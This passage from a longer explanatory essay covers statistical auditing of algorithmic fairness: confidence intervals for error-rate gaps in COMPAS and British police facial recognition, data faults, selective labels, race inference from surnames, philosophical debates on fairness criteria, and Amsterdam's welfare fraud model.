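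The burglary case fits the laboratory's finding of a high false positive rate for Asian men, but software with no gap between groups would still falsely match some Asian men. To connect the gap with arrests, an auditor would need to know how many people in each group police wrongly arrested after a match, and how many searches and candidates each group accounted for. Lord Alton asked the home secretary how many wrongful arrests there had been and how the department was tracking them.

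Police forces may not have the records to answer. CaraComp lists missing logs among the inspectors' findings, and Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch warned that people could become suspects without learning why. Because police do not always record that they ran a search, a lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence of safety. A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced new legislation in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), including an independent watchdog to oversee police use of the technology.

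## Chance, sampling and missing data in a measured gap

ProPublica's sample contains the people one county happened to arrest and score in 2013 and 2014. A sample from other years would have contained different people and shown a somewhat different gap between Black and white defendants. An auditor therefore has to check that neither chance nor a fault in the data produced a gap before looking for its cause.

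### An interval for the COMPAS gap

In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, a gap of 21.4 percentage points. Each rate has a standard error, which measures how far a rate in a sample typically falls from the long-run rate. For a rate p among n people, the square of the standard error is p(1 − p)/n. The two groups contain different people, so the squares add, and the standard error of the gap is

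√(0.448 × 0.552/1,795 + 0.235 × 0.765/1,488) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here that is about 3.2 points, which gives an interval from roughly 18 to 25 points. If auditors repeated the study many times with new defendants, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the long-run gap. The estimate is 13 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a serious explanation for the gap. The ratio of the two rates is also fairly precise, at 1.9 with an interval from 1.7 to 2.1.

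The interval accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled, so it would be just as narrow if the reporters had matched half the names to the wrong criminal records.

### A ratio that rests on one false match

In the British police test, at a threshold of 0.80, searches for volunteers who were not in the database returned a false match 4.0% of the time for Asian volunteers, 5.5% for Black volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. The Asian and Black rates were about 100 and 140 times the white rate. The National Physical Laboratory published these rates without the underlying counts, but its other figures suggest what the counts were.

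The laboratory reported a false match rate of 0.04% for white volunteers, with a standard error of 0.04%. White people were 168 of the 401 volunteers, so they probably account for about 1,640 of the 3,914 searches. A single false match in 1,640 searches would be a rate of 0.06%. The laboratory may have averaged over volunteers instead of searches, which can give a slightly different figure. In an average over people, the standard error equals the rate when one person accounts for all the false matches. The white rate therefore seems to come from one volunteer, and probably from one search.

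Without that false match, the white rate would have been zero and the ratios infinite. A second one like it would have halved the ratios. Even if the searches were independent, one false match in 1,640 is consistent with a long-run white rate from about 0.002% to 0.34%. The ratio for Black volunteers could then be as low as 16 or as high as several thousand.

The searches were not independent, because each volunteer supplied about ten photographs. If a woman closely resembles someone in the database, several of her photographs may produce the same false match. For the 111 Black volunteers, who probably account for about 1,080 searches, the formula for independent searches gives a standard error of 0.7 points. The laboratory reported 1.5 points, so it seems to have allowed for the repetition. Only about 230 independent searches would be needed to give the same standard error as these 1,080.

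The difference between the Black and white rates is much more reliable than their ratio. The difference is 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from about 2.5 to 8.4, and one more false match for a white volunteer would hardly change it. The test is therefore good evidence of a real gap, even though it can't reliably establish that the ratio is "100 to 1".

### Differences and ratios

Differences and ratios can also move in opposite directions when both are measured precisely. These are the false positive rates from the police test at four thresholds:

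| Threshold | Black volunteers | White volunteers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 points | 4 |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 points | 10 |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 points | About 140 |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 points | Undefined |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removed most of the gap when measured as a difference, but made it 30 times worse when measured as a ratio. The difference is the better guide to harm, because multiplying it by the number of searches gives the number of extra false matches. In 1,000 searches for absent people from each group, Black people's photographs would produce about 394 more false matches than white people's at 0.70, and about 55 more at 0.80. The ratio describes how unevenly the remaining errors fall, which can help in looking for a cause.

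A ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. At a threshold of 0.85, the software found the right person in 99.2% of searches for Asian volunteers who were in the database and 96.8% of those for Black volunteers. The ratio of these success rates is close to 1, but the software missed Black volunteers four times as often as Asian volunteers. The difference is 2.4 percentage points whether the auditor counts successes or failures. Publishing both rates, with the number of people and errors behind each, lets readers calculate the comparison they need.

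### When a group is too small to judge

Many audits compare a gap with a fixed limit and ignore sample size. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, for example, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as a warning sign. An employer who hires five of ten men and three of ten women fails the rule, though chance could easily explain the result. An employer who hires 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 82%, even though the gap is too large to put down to chance in groups of that size.

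*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed limit with a test that adapts to group size. The auditor counts the people with favourable and unfavourable decisions, inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor calculates the interval for the gap with a standard formula. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the counts and draws many plausible sets of rates. The interval is then the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.

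They tried the new test on models they had trained on the Broward data and on American census data, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. For some small groups in the Broward data, a fixed limit of ten points signalled unfairness in about half of the splits, while the new test consistently found too little evidence. For a large group in the census data, the new test detected a gap that the fixed limit had missed.

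Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect a disadvantage whatever the result, which Ferrara and colleagues call a resolution limit. If a system rejects half of the population, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections for the test to detect a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of the population, even 34 rejections out of 34 are not enough, because long runs of rejections are more likely to occur by chance when nearly everyone is rejected.

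*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. The COMPAS gap would count as about 18 points instead of 21. A 15-point gap with an interval from −5 to 35 would count as zero because the interval includes zero. A zero is not evidence of parity, since the group may be too small to show a gap. Readers therefore also need the interval and the size of the group.

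Audit software has begun to include these precautions. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing models on many subgroups, gives an interval for every result and uses a different method for the AUC in groups of 50 or fewer, where the usual one is unreliable. Users can also set a minimum group size, which keeps noisy results out of a report but excludes the people about whom the least is known.

The burden of proof matters a lot for small groups. If auditors presume a system fair until they find a significant gap, a developer benefits from collecting little data on minorities. Requiring the developer to show that any gap is small makes scarce data count against the system instead. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes fairness metrics based on hypothesis tests and reports experiments in which using these metrics encouraged collecting more data.

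### Testing many groups at once

Testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one gap will look significant by chance. The police test compared false positives and correct identifications by sex, by ethnicity, by age, and between women and men within each of three ethnic groups, for a total of twelve main comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, twelve independent tests would produce at least one "significant" gap 46% of the time (1 − 0.95^12), even if no real gap existed.

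The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Here, the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, must then be below 0.004. The ethnic gap in false positives and the gap between Black women and Black men both meet this standard, with p-values below 0.001. The overall gap between women and men, with a p-value of 0.025, does not. The laboratory wrote that it did not need such a correction, which is true of its main finding but not of the overall gap between women and men. But it was right that stricter standards make it easier to miss real differences.

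Auditors can't avoid the problem by testing only a few broad groups. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a system that flags all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. If the four subgroups formed by race and sex are equally large, it flags half of Black people, half of white people, half of men and half of women. An audit by race or by sex alone would find perfect parity, although the system flags everyone in two subgroups and no one in the other two.

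An audit that tested every conceivable group would find any imperfect system unfair, because the people the system gets wrong are themselves a group. Kearns and colleagues therefore test only groups that a simple rule about protected traits can define, such as "Black women over 50". They also multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so a 30-point gap for 2% of people counts for less than a 2-point gap for 40%. The weighting keeps noise in tiny groups from dominating the audit, but Ferrara and colleagues cite the objection that it may not protect small groups that a system treats very badly.

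With this weighting, the data an auditor needs grow roughly in line with the number of traits, even though each yes-or-no trait doubles the number of groups. Finding a badly treated group is harder. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is essentially the same problem as predicting the system's decisions from protected traits alone. If a rule about race, sex and age predicts who gets flagged better than guessing, the people who fit the rule are a group worth examining. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can solve this problem in every case. But ordinary prediction software often works well in practice, and Kearns and colleagues used it to search groups defined by 18 traits in a dataset on crime in American communities.

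*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) separates two tasks that need different guarantees. An auditor can flag groups that a system may treat badly, where a few false alarms are tolerable, or certify that any gap is within some bound, where a mistake could leave people unprotected. Both tasks rely on the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the audit data, with repeats allowed, to estimate how much each result varies.

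For the first task, they looked for groups in the Broward data whose false positive rate was at least five points above the average. They tested about 50 combinations of race, sex and age and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. Their procedure ranks the groups by p-value, smallest first, and loosens the limit down the list. With 50 groups, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.002 and the tenth smallest below 0.02. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants it traced the disparity to the younger ones. This is a useful diagnostic clue because it points to how COMPAS uses age.

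For the second task, Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that flagged Black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than flagged white defendants. That guarantee depends on accurate records, and ProPublica's had a fault that affects this measure in particular.

### The 998 people ProPublica should have dropped

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* describes how the economist Matias Barenstein found the fault by plotting when the people in ProPublica's two-year sample had received their scores. The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have two years of follow-up. But the sample included 998 people scored after that date, all of them reoffenders, because ProPublica had applied the cutoff only to people who did not reoffend.

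Removing them cuts the sample from 7,214 people to 6,216 and the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. As a check, Barenstein estimated the rate from all 10,331 people with usable records, using a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up, and got 34%, close to the corrected figure.

The corrected counts by race show which measures the mistake affected:

| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
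|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

All of the 998 had a new arrest, so removing them does not change the false positive rate. The false negative rate barely changes, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of them and 63% of the other reoffenders. A predictive value can change more, because it is calculated from both people who reoffended and people who did not. Excluding the 998 removes 623 of the 2,035 correct flags and none of the 1,282 false ones, so the share of flags that were correct falls from 61% to 52%.

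ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, with the same interval as before. Northpointe's claim of equal predictive values looks somewhat weaker. The predictive value was 3.8 points higher for Black defendants in the original counts, at the edge of statistical significance, and is 6.0 points higher in the corrected counts, with an interval from about 2 to 10. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the fault when they used the same data to criticise ProPublica.

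The sampling interval did not reflect the problem. It extended only 1.7 points on either side of the overall predictive value of 61%, but the correction changed that value by nine points.

Other people are missing from both versions. ProPublica could not find case records for 719 of the 11,757 people it started with, and it left out 756 for no evident reason, though some people are in both counts. Barenstein also notes that someone who moved to another state and was arrested there may appear in the data as not having reoffended. Any of these problems could change the gap if it were more common in one group, but the data do not show whether it was.

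### Outcomes that nobody could observe

Some outcomes are missing because of the decisions an audit is meant to examine. A court learns whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives lending as another example, since banks never see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

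Suppose that each of two groups contains 100 people who would not reoffend if released, and a score flags 40 of them, so the true false positive rate is 40% in both. Judges release everyone without a flag. They detain many of the flagged people in group A but few of those in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, not flagged, no new arrest | 60 | 60 |
| Released, flagged, no new arrest | 20 | 36 |
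| Flagged and detained, outcome unknown | 40 | 8 |
| False positive rate among people released | 25% | 37.5% |
| False positive rate if no detained person would have reoffended | 50% | 42% |

An auditor who used only the released defendants would report a 12.5-point gap against group B that doesn't exist. Harmless members of group A were locked up more often than those of group B. Without further assumptions, the auditor can say only that the rate is between 25% and 50% in group A and between 37.5% and 42% in group B. These ranges overlap, so the data don't show which group has the higher rate.

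Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that bounds of this kind can still support firm conclusions. In some cases, an auditor can construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and has selection rates at least as equal, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. To get a single estimate instead of a range, the auditor must assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would have the same average outcome whether or not they were released. That is doubtful in bail hearings, where judges also respond to unrecorded factors. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers filling the gaps with a model's predictions, which makes the audit depend on that model. It also points out that selection rates avoid the problem because they require no outcomes.

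The Broward data have a mild form of this problem. ProPublica counted people as not reoffending only if they had spent two years outside jail or prison. Among people with no new arrest, that rule excluded about 10% of those scored in 2013 and up to 29% of those scored just before the April 2014 cutoff. If people with high scores spent longer in custody, the sample has too few high scorers with no new arrest, and both groups' false positive rates are too low. The effect on the gap between those rates depends on whom the county held in each group.

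### Guessing race from names and addresses

ProPublica used racial classifications from the sheriff's office, but many organisations have no such records. American law even forbids lenders to collect them in some cases. The standard substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place).

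In a neighbourhood that is 30% Black and 70% white, a person whose surname is twice as common among Black people as among white people has a 46% probability of being Black (odds of 0.3 × 2 to 0.7). This calculation assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each racial group. This assumption fails for broad categories such as "Asian", whose members have different surnames and settle in different places depending on their families' origins.

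Even accurate probabilities of each person's race can give the wrong gap. Suppose 100 people share a surname and neighbourhood, and 50 are Black and 50 white. A system flags 25 of the Black people and 10 of the white people, a gap of 30 percentage points. An auditor who does not know anyone's race counts each person as half Black and half white. Each group then gets half of the 35 flags, so both rates are 35% and the measured gap is zero. This method detects only differences between neighbourhoods and surnames, so it understates the gap whenever one group fares worse than neighbours from the other group with the same surnames.

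McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, measured the error with North Carolina's voter file, which records race. The true gap between Black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 points, but the usual method put it at 24.1. This error does not shrink as the sample grows. Their own method gave 48.5 points, but it assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and place, so it is unsuitable where someone may be discriminating by name.

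The other common approach, which assigns each person to the most probable race, can overstate or understate a disparity. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) cites studies of mortgage applications in which using inferred race overstated the disparities. One plausible reason is that people the method classifies as Black mostly live in segregated neighbourhoods, where applicants of any race may be poorer and more likely to be refused.

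The errors are also uneven. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) attributes part of this to the census, which often undercounts minorities and omits many of their rarer surnames from its tables. Such tables seldom exist outside the United States. *ℓBISG* (2026) estimates the probabilities from lists of names associated with each group, and its output can be used in McCartan and colleagues' correction. An auditor who must rely on inferred race should therefore keep the probabilities and treat a small gap from simple weighting as a likely underestimate.

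## What a gap is evidence of

A gap that survives checks for chance and faulty records can still have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy. An auditor can test for the common ones in turn:

| Possible cause | What the auditor does | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different base rates | Calculates how large a gap the base rates would produce, and compares outcomes among people with the same score | Each person's score, outcome and group |
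| Mismeasured outcome | Repeats the comparison with a second measure of the thing that matters | A measure from a separate source |
| Less informative inputs for one group | Fits a model to each group, or adds inputs, to see whether predictions improve | Each person's inputs and outcome |
| Badly placed threshold | Recalculates both error rates at other thresholds and weighs them by their costs | Raw scores, and a judgement of what each error costs |
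| Unequal use | Compares what happened to people with the same score | Records of the decisions that followed |

An auditor has to check the outcome a model predicts before checking its inputs. Otherwise the auditor may make the model better at predicting a distorted outcome.

### From a gap to a cause

An auditor checks base rates first because the counts are usually already available. In Broward County, differences in base rates explain much of the gap. But the rates come from arrest records, so the auditor then checks whether those records are accurate.

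Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, recalls a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court considered what a gap in arrest rates showed. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and it defended the law with arrest figures for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home. More arrest data would not have resolved that doubt, but breath tests of randomly chosen drivers would have helped because they do not depend on whom an officer decides to arrest.

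The inputs may also predict the outcome differently in different groups. COMPAS overstated women's risk relative to men's in Broward. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and that this two-point difference held across the scale. The remedy is to use sex in the prediction. Wisconsin does so with separate tools for men and women, and its supreme court accepted the practice in 2016 because it made the scores more accurate. If nobody recorded the facts that predict the outcome for one group, a separate model will not help and the developer needs new data.

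A badly placed threshold can widen a gap even when the scores are accurate. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's simplest model, a court should detain a defendant when the risk of a crime is at least

cost of detention / value of preventing the crime.

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the threshold for detention is a 50% risk. A court that accepted those values but detained everyone above 30% would wrong people in every group, and would wrong the most people in whichever group had the most members between 30% and 50%. An auditor can use the scores to count those people, but how much good preventing a crime does and how much harm detention does are moral and political judgements.

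Finally, people may respond differently to the same score depending on the person's group. If judges detained Black defendants who scored a 6 but released white defendants with the same score, an audit of the scores alone would miss the disparity. An auditor needs records of the judges' decisions and of whatever else the judges knew. These records are often the hardest to get, as the missing logs of British police searches show.

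Several causes can operate at once, so finding one does not rule out the others. In the healthcare audit, changing the label removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients, leaving 16% unexplained.

### Hellman: a reason to suspect unfairness

Scholars disagree about how much moral weight a gap carries before anyone knows its cause. Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks it carries some. She starts by distinguishing what to believe from what to do. A doctor recommended rabies shots for a baby who had been in a house with a bat. The baby almost certainly did not have rabies, but untreated rabies kills. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. In each case, the right action depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the evidence.

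A judge can use equal predictive values to decide how much to believe a score, but fairness usually concerns how people are treated. Hellman therefore looks at how a system balances its two kinds of error. She divides each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate and calls equality between the groups' ratios "error ratio parity". In ProPublica's counts, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist, while criminal courts let guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. For Black defendants, COMPAS appeared to balance errors somewhat as airport security does, and for white defendants somewhat as criminal courts do.

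Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading, because a group's error rates also depend on how risk is spread within it. For example, the invented court that flagged everyone with a risk of at least 50% treated equally risky people alike, yet the ratio was 6 in its group A and about 0.3 in its group B.

Her remaining, more modest claim is that unequal ratios suggest "something is likely amiss". She gives two reasons to investigate. The data may be wrong, particularly for a group with a history of mistreatment, or the data may be right and the system may compound an earlier injustice. For example, if Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, a score that uses schooling turns the first wrong into a reason for longer detention. The same worry arises if a parole board counts it against prisoners that they were abused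 as children, even if people abused as children do reoffend more often.

Hellman argues that the error ratio is useful even if different base rates already give a reason to check the data, because better data cost money and the ratio shows how much the mistakes matter to the people they affect. That is a good argument for using a gap to decide which systems to investigate first. But it doesn't make equal ratios reassuring, because a score that penalised people for bad schooling would compound an injustice even if its error ratios matched.

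The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose view Hellman discusses, would weigh the harms and benefits for a minority as a whole. Much violent crime occurs within racial groups, so detaining a dangerous Black defendant may protect other Black people. Hellman responds with the example of an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men a C. Unprepared men who never took the exam may benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that would not make it fair to the men who took it. Hellman is right about fairness to the people a system scores, but a county deciding whether to use a score at all should also consider possible victims of crime, as Huq does.

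### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) asks whether any statistical comparison is necessary for fairness. He imagines people who are each randomly assigned a coin and one of two rooms. Every coin is labeled with its true probability of landing heads. An algorithm uses the labeled probability as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

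Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 75% and 8 with coins labelled 12.5%. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 60% and 10 labelled 40%. If the coins land in exactly those proportions, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Selection rate | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
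| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The algorithm makes the best possible predictions and ignores which room a person is in, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet it fails ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, including Hellman's error ratio, even when base rates are equal. If a perfectly fair algorithm can fail a criterion, that criterion cannot be necessary for fairness. The algorithm meets only calibration, which Hedden thinks may be necessary because otherwise the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups. He doesn't think calibration is sufficient.

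The argument succeeds against the view that fairness always requires equal error rates. It is much weaker against using a gap as a diagnostic, and Hedden accepts this, allowing that failing one of these criteria may be some evidence of unfairness. In his example, everyone already knows that the labels are true and that nobody's room affected their coin, whereas an auditor of COMPAS is trying to find out whether the equivalent claims hold for arrest records and race.

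*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi. They hold that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, so a criterion that does not matter for coins might still matter for people. Hedden had acknowledged that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and influences people's lives, but a single counterexample is enough for his narrow conclusion. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, a book chapter, challenges calibration, the one criterion he kept. It argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, so they should not treat it as unfair in algorithms either. On that view, correcting unequal false positive rates is acceptable in principle.

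Hedden also describes a case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that every coin in room A lands heads 10% of the time and every coin in room B 30% of the time. The only way to calibrate the scores is to base them on the room. If fairness required both calibration and ignoring group membership, no algorithm could be fair here. Hedden would drop the requirement to ignore group membership, as Wisconsin did when it adopted separate tools for men and women.

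### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves even slightly unfair. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course. In both sections, 80% of the papers given a B deserved a B, and the other 20% deserved an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
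| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get a B in his section as in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long argues that if a gap gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint of unfair treatment based on that gap.

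This argument is convincing about Filbert if his paper would have been the same in either section. But a single standard misgraded 40% of the A papers in Section 2 and only 10% in Section 1, so the A papers in Section 2 must have looked more like B papers to the teacher. That could be luck, or Section 2's tutor may have taught a style of argument that the teacher undervalues. If the tutor's teaching is the reason, the grading is at fault, and Filbert has a reason to wish he had been in Section 1. The false positive rates would then be a clue to a fault that the equal 80% figures would not reveal.

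Long's other main argument is about what equalising false positive rates would require. Suppose a county used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate, and equalising the rates would mean raising the threshold for them. Some Black defendants would then lose the money while equally risky white defendants received it. Long suggests that equal false positive rates seem attractive in the bail case partly because they happen to favour the disadvantaged group there.

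Long argues instead that fairness depends on the threshold. A threshold reflects how bad each kind of mistake is, so it should be the same for two groups unless mistakes harm one of them more. If detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, a higher threshold for them could be fair, whatever the base rates. Long also allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Needless detentions may do more harm where they are common, and unequal rates may be a symptom of miscalibration or underlying inequality, which gives "reason to scrutinize the decision process". He and Hellman therefore disagree less about using a gap as a diagnostic than their conclusions suggest.

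### What enforcing parity can cost

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) work through an example from lung cancer screening, using a risk model and data from a national screening trial. The recommended threshold for a scan is a 2% risk of cancer, at which its expected benefits roughly equal its downsides, such as time, stress and needless biopsies.

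| Group | Share above 2% risk | Share of cancers missed at 2% | Threshold for equal screening rates | Threshold for equal shares missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Enforcing either kind of parity would deny scans to some Black people who should expect to benefit, and would send Asian and Hispanic people for scans that would probably do them more harm than good. The share of cancers missed among Hispanic people is high, at 44%, because many of those who developed cancer had a low estimated risk. An auditor should ask whether better inputs to the model would have identified these people. Lowering the threshold would find more of their cancers, but only by also scanning many people with equally low estimated risk who would not develop cancer.

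The size of the harm depends on how far the thresholds move. If every scan costs the same and every detected cancer brings the same benefit, a Hispanic person with a 1.1% risk can expect a benefit worth 55% of the scan's cost. A Black person with a risk just under 2.3%, whom the new rule would leave out, loses a net benefit worth at most 15% of that cost. Coots and colleagues found a similar effect in diabetes screening. A model that ignored race was badly miscalibrated, but adding race changed the recommendation for only 6% of people, most of them close to the threshold, and raised the total benefit by an estimated 0.2%. Small departures from the best threshold can therefore be acceptable if they serve some other aim.

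The argument also assumes that the threshold is right for everyone and that the risk estimates are sound. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept exceptions, for example when mistakes harm one group more or when a decision about one person affects others. *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) objects more broadly that most definitions of algorithmic bias start from the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and treat bias as a departure from them. Kasy would study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. His objection applies strongly to a bank that chooses its threshold to maximise profit, but less to the lung cancer example, which counts harms and benefits to the patients.

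In a 2023 version of their review, written with three more colleagues, Corbett-Davies and Goel reported that formal fairness constraints typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that another available policy would do better on every aim. This is a serious objection to using parity as a target. In their original review, they also called error-rate comparisons poor diagnostics, but that claim is harder to reconcile with their own example of the bank that uses calibrated scores to discriminate by postcode.

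### Amsterdam makes parity a target

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system for detecting errors and fraud in welfare applications, and it gave journalists unusual access to the results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, Smart Check, which scored applications using 15 pieces of information, none explicitly about sex or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

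The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff then checked its choices without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
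| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Doing so would still leave unequal risks for applicants who had done nothing wrong. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

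To close the gap, the city reweighted past cases in the training data. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among the remaining cases it did the reverse. This pushes a model to flag more Western applicants and fewer non-Western ones, whatever caused the original gap. The labels were one possible cause. They came from caseworkers' past judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation, and caseworkers may have been quicker to suspect foreigners.

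On the test data, the method made non-Western and Western applicants nearly equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Before the change, non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely to be. But the gap between these groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls the first of these trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. That is too strong, because a more accurate model could have narrowed both gaps, though some trade-off was likely with a model of much the same accuracy.

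The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach and cited the city's own bias analysis. From June to August 2023, Smart Check processed all incoming applications in a live pilot. The gap returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number rose, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers. The city shelved the system in November.

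Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra wrong flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The reversal is harder to explain. The pilot was short and the published ratios have no confidence intervals, so chance may explain part of it. Lighthouse Reports also depended on the city to run its tests, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. Still, parity on one set of applications clearly did not guarantee parity on the next. The pilot was a sensible precaution because it gave the city the evidence it needed to stop.

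Another option is to change what happens after someone is flagged. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that courts should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible, and that a risk cannot justify coercion if nobody can measure it without racial distortion. If Amsterdam had responded to a flag by helping the applicant correct the form, a wrong flag would have harmed the applicant much less.

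### Disparities in American law

American employment law uses gaps between groups much like a diagnostic. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal without intent to discriminate, but only if the employer cannot justify it. Corbett-Davies and Goel recount how the Supreme Court established this in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black workers. The Court ruled against the company because the diploma had little to do with job performance. The same disparity would have been lawful if the job had required a diploma.

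The four-fifths ratio belongs at the start of such an inquiry. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, although computer scientists often treat it as one. They call it a crude test that flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do. The lung cancer threshold is an example of the first problem. It selects 35% of Asian people and 74% of Black people for screening because their estimated risks differ, and the resulting ratio of 0.47 is below the four-fifths mark.

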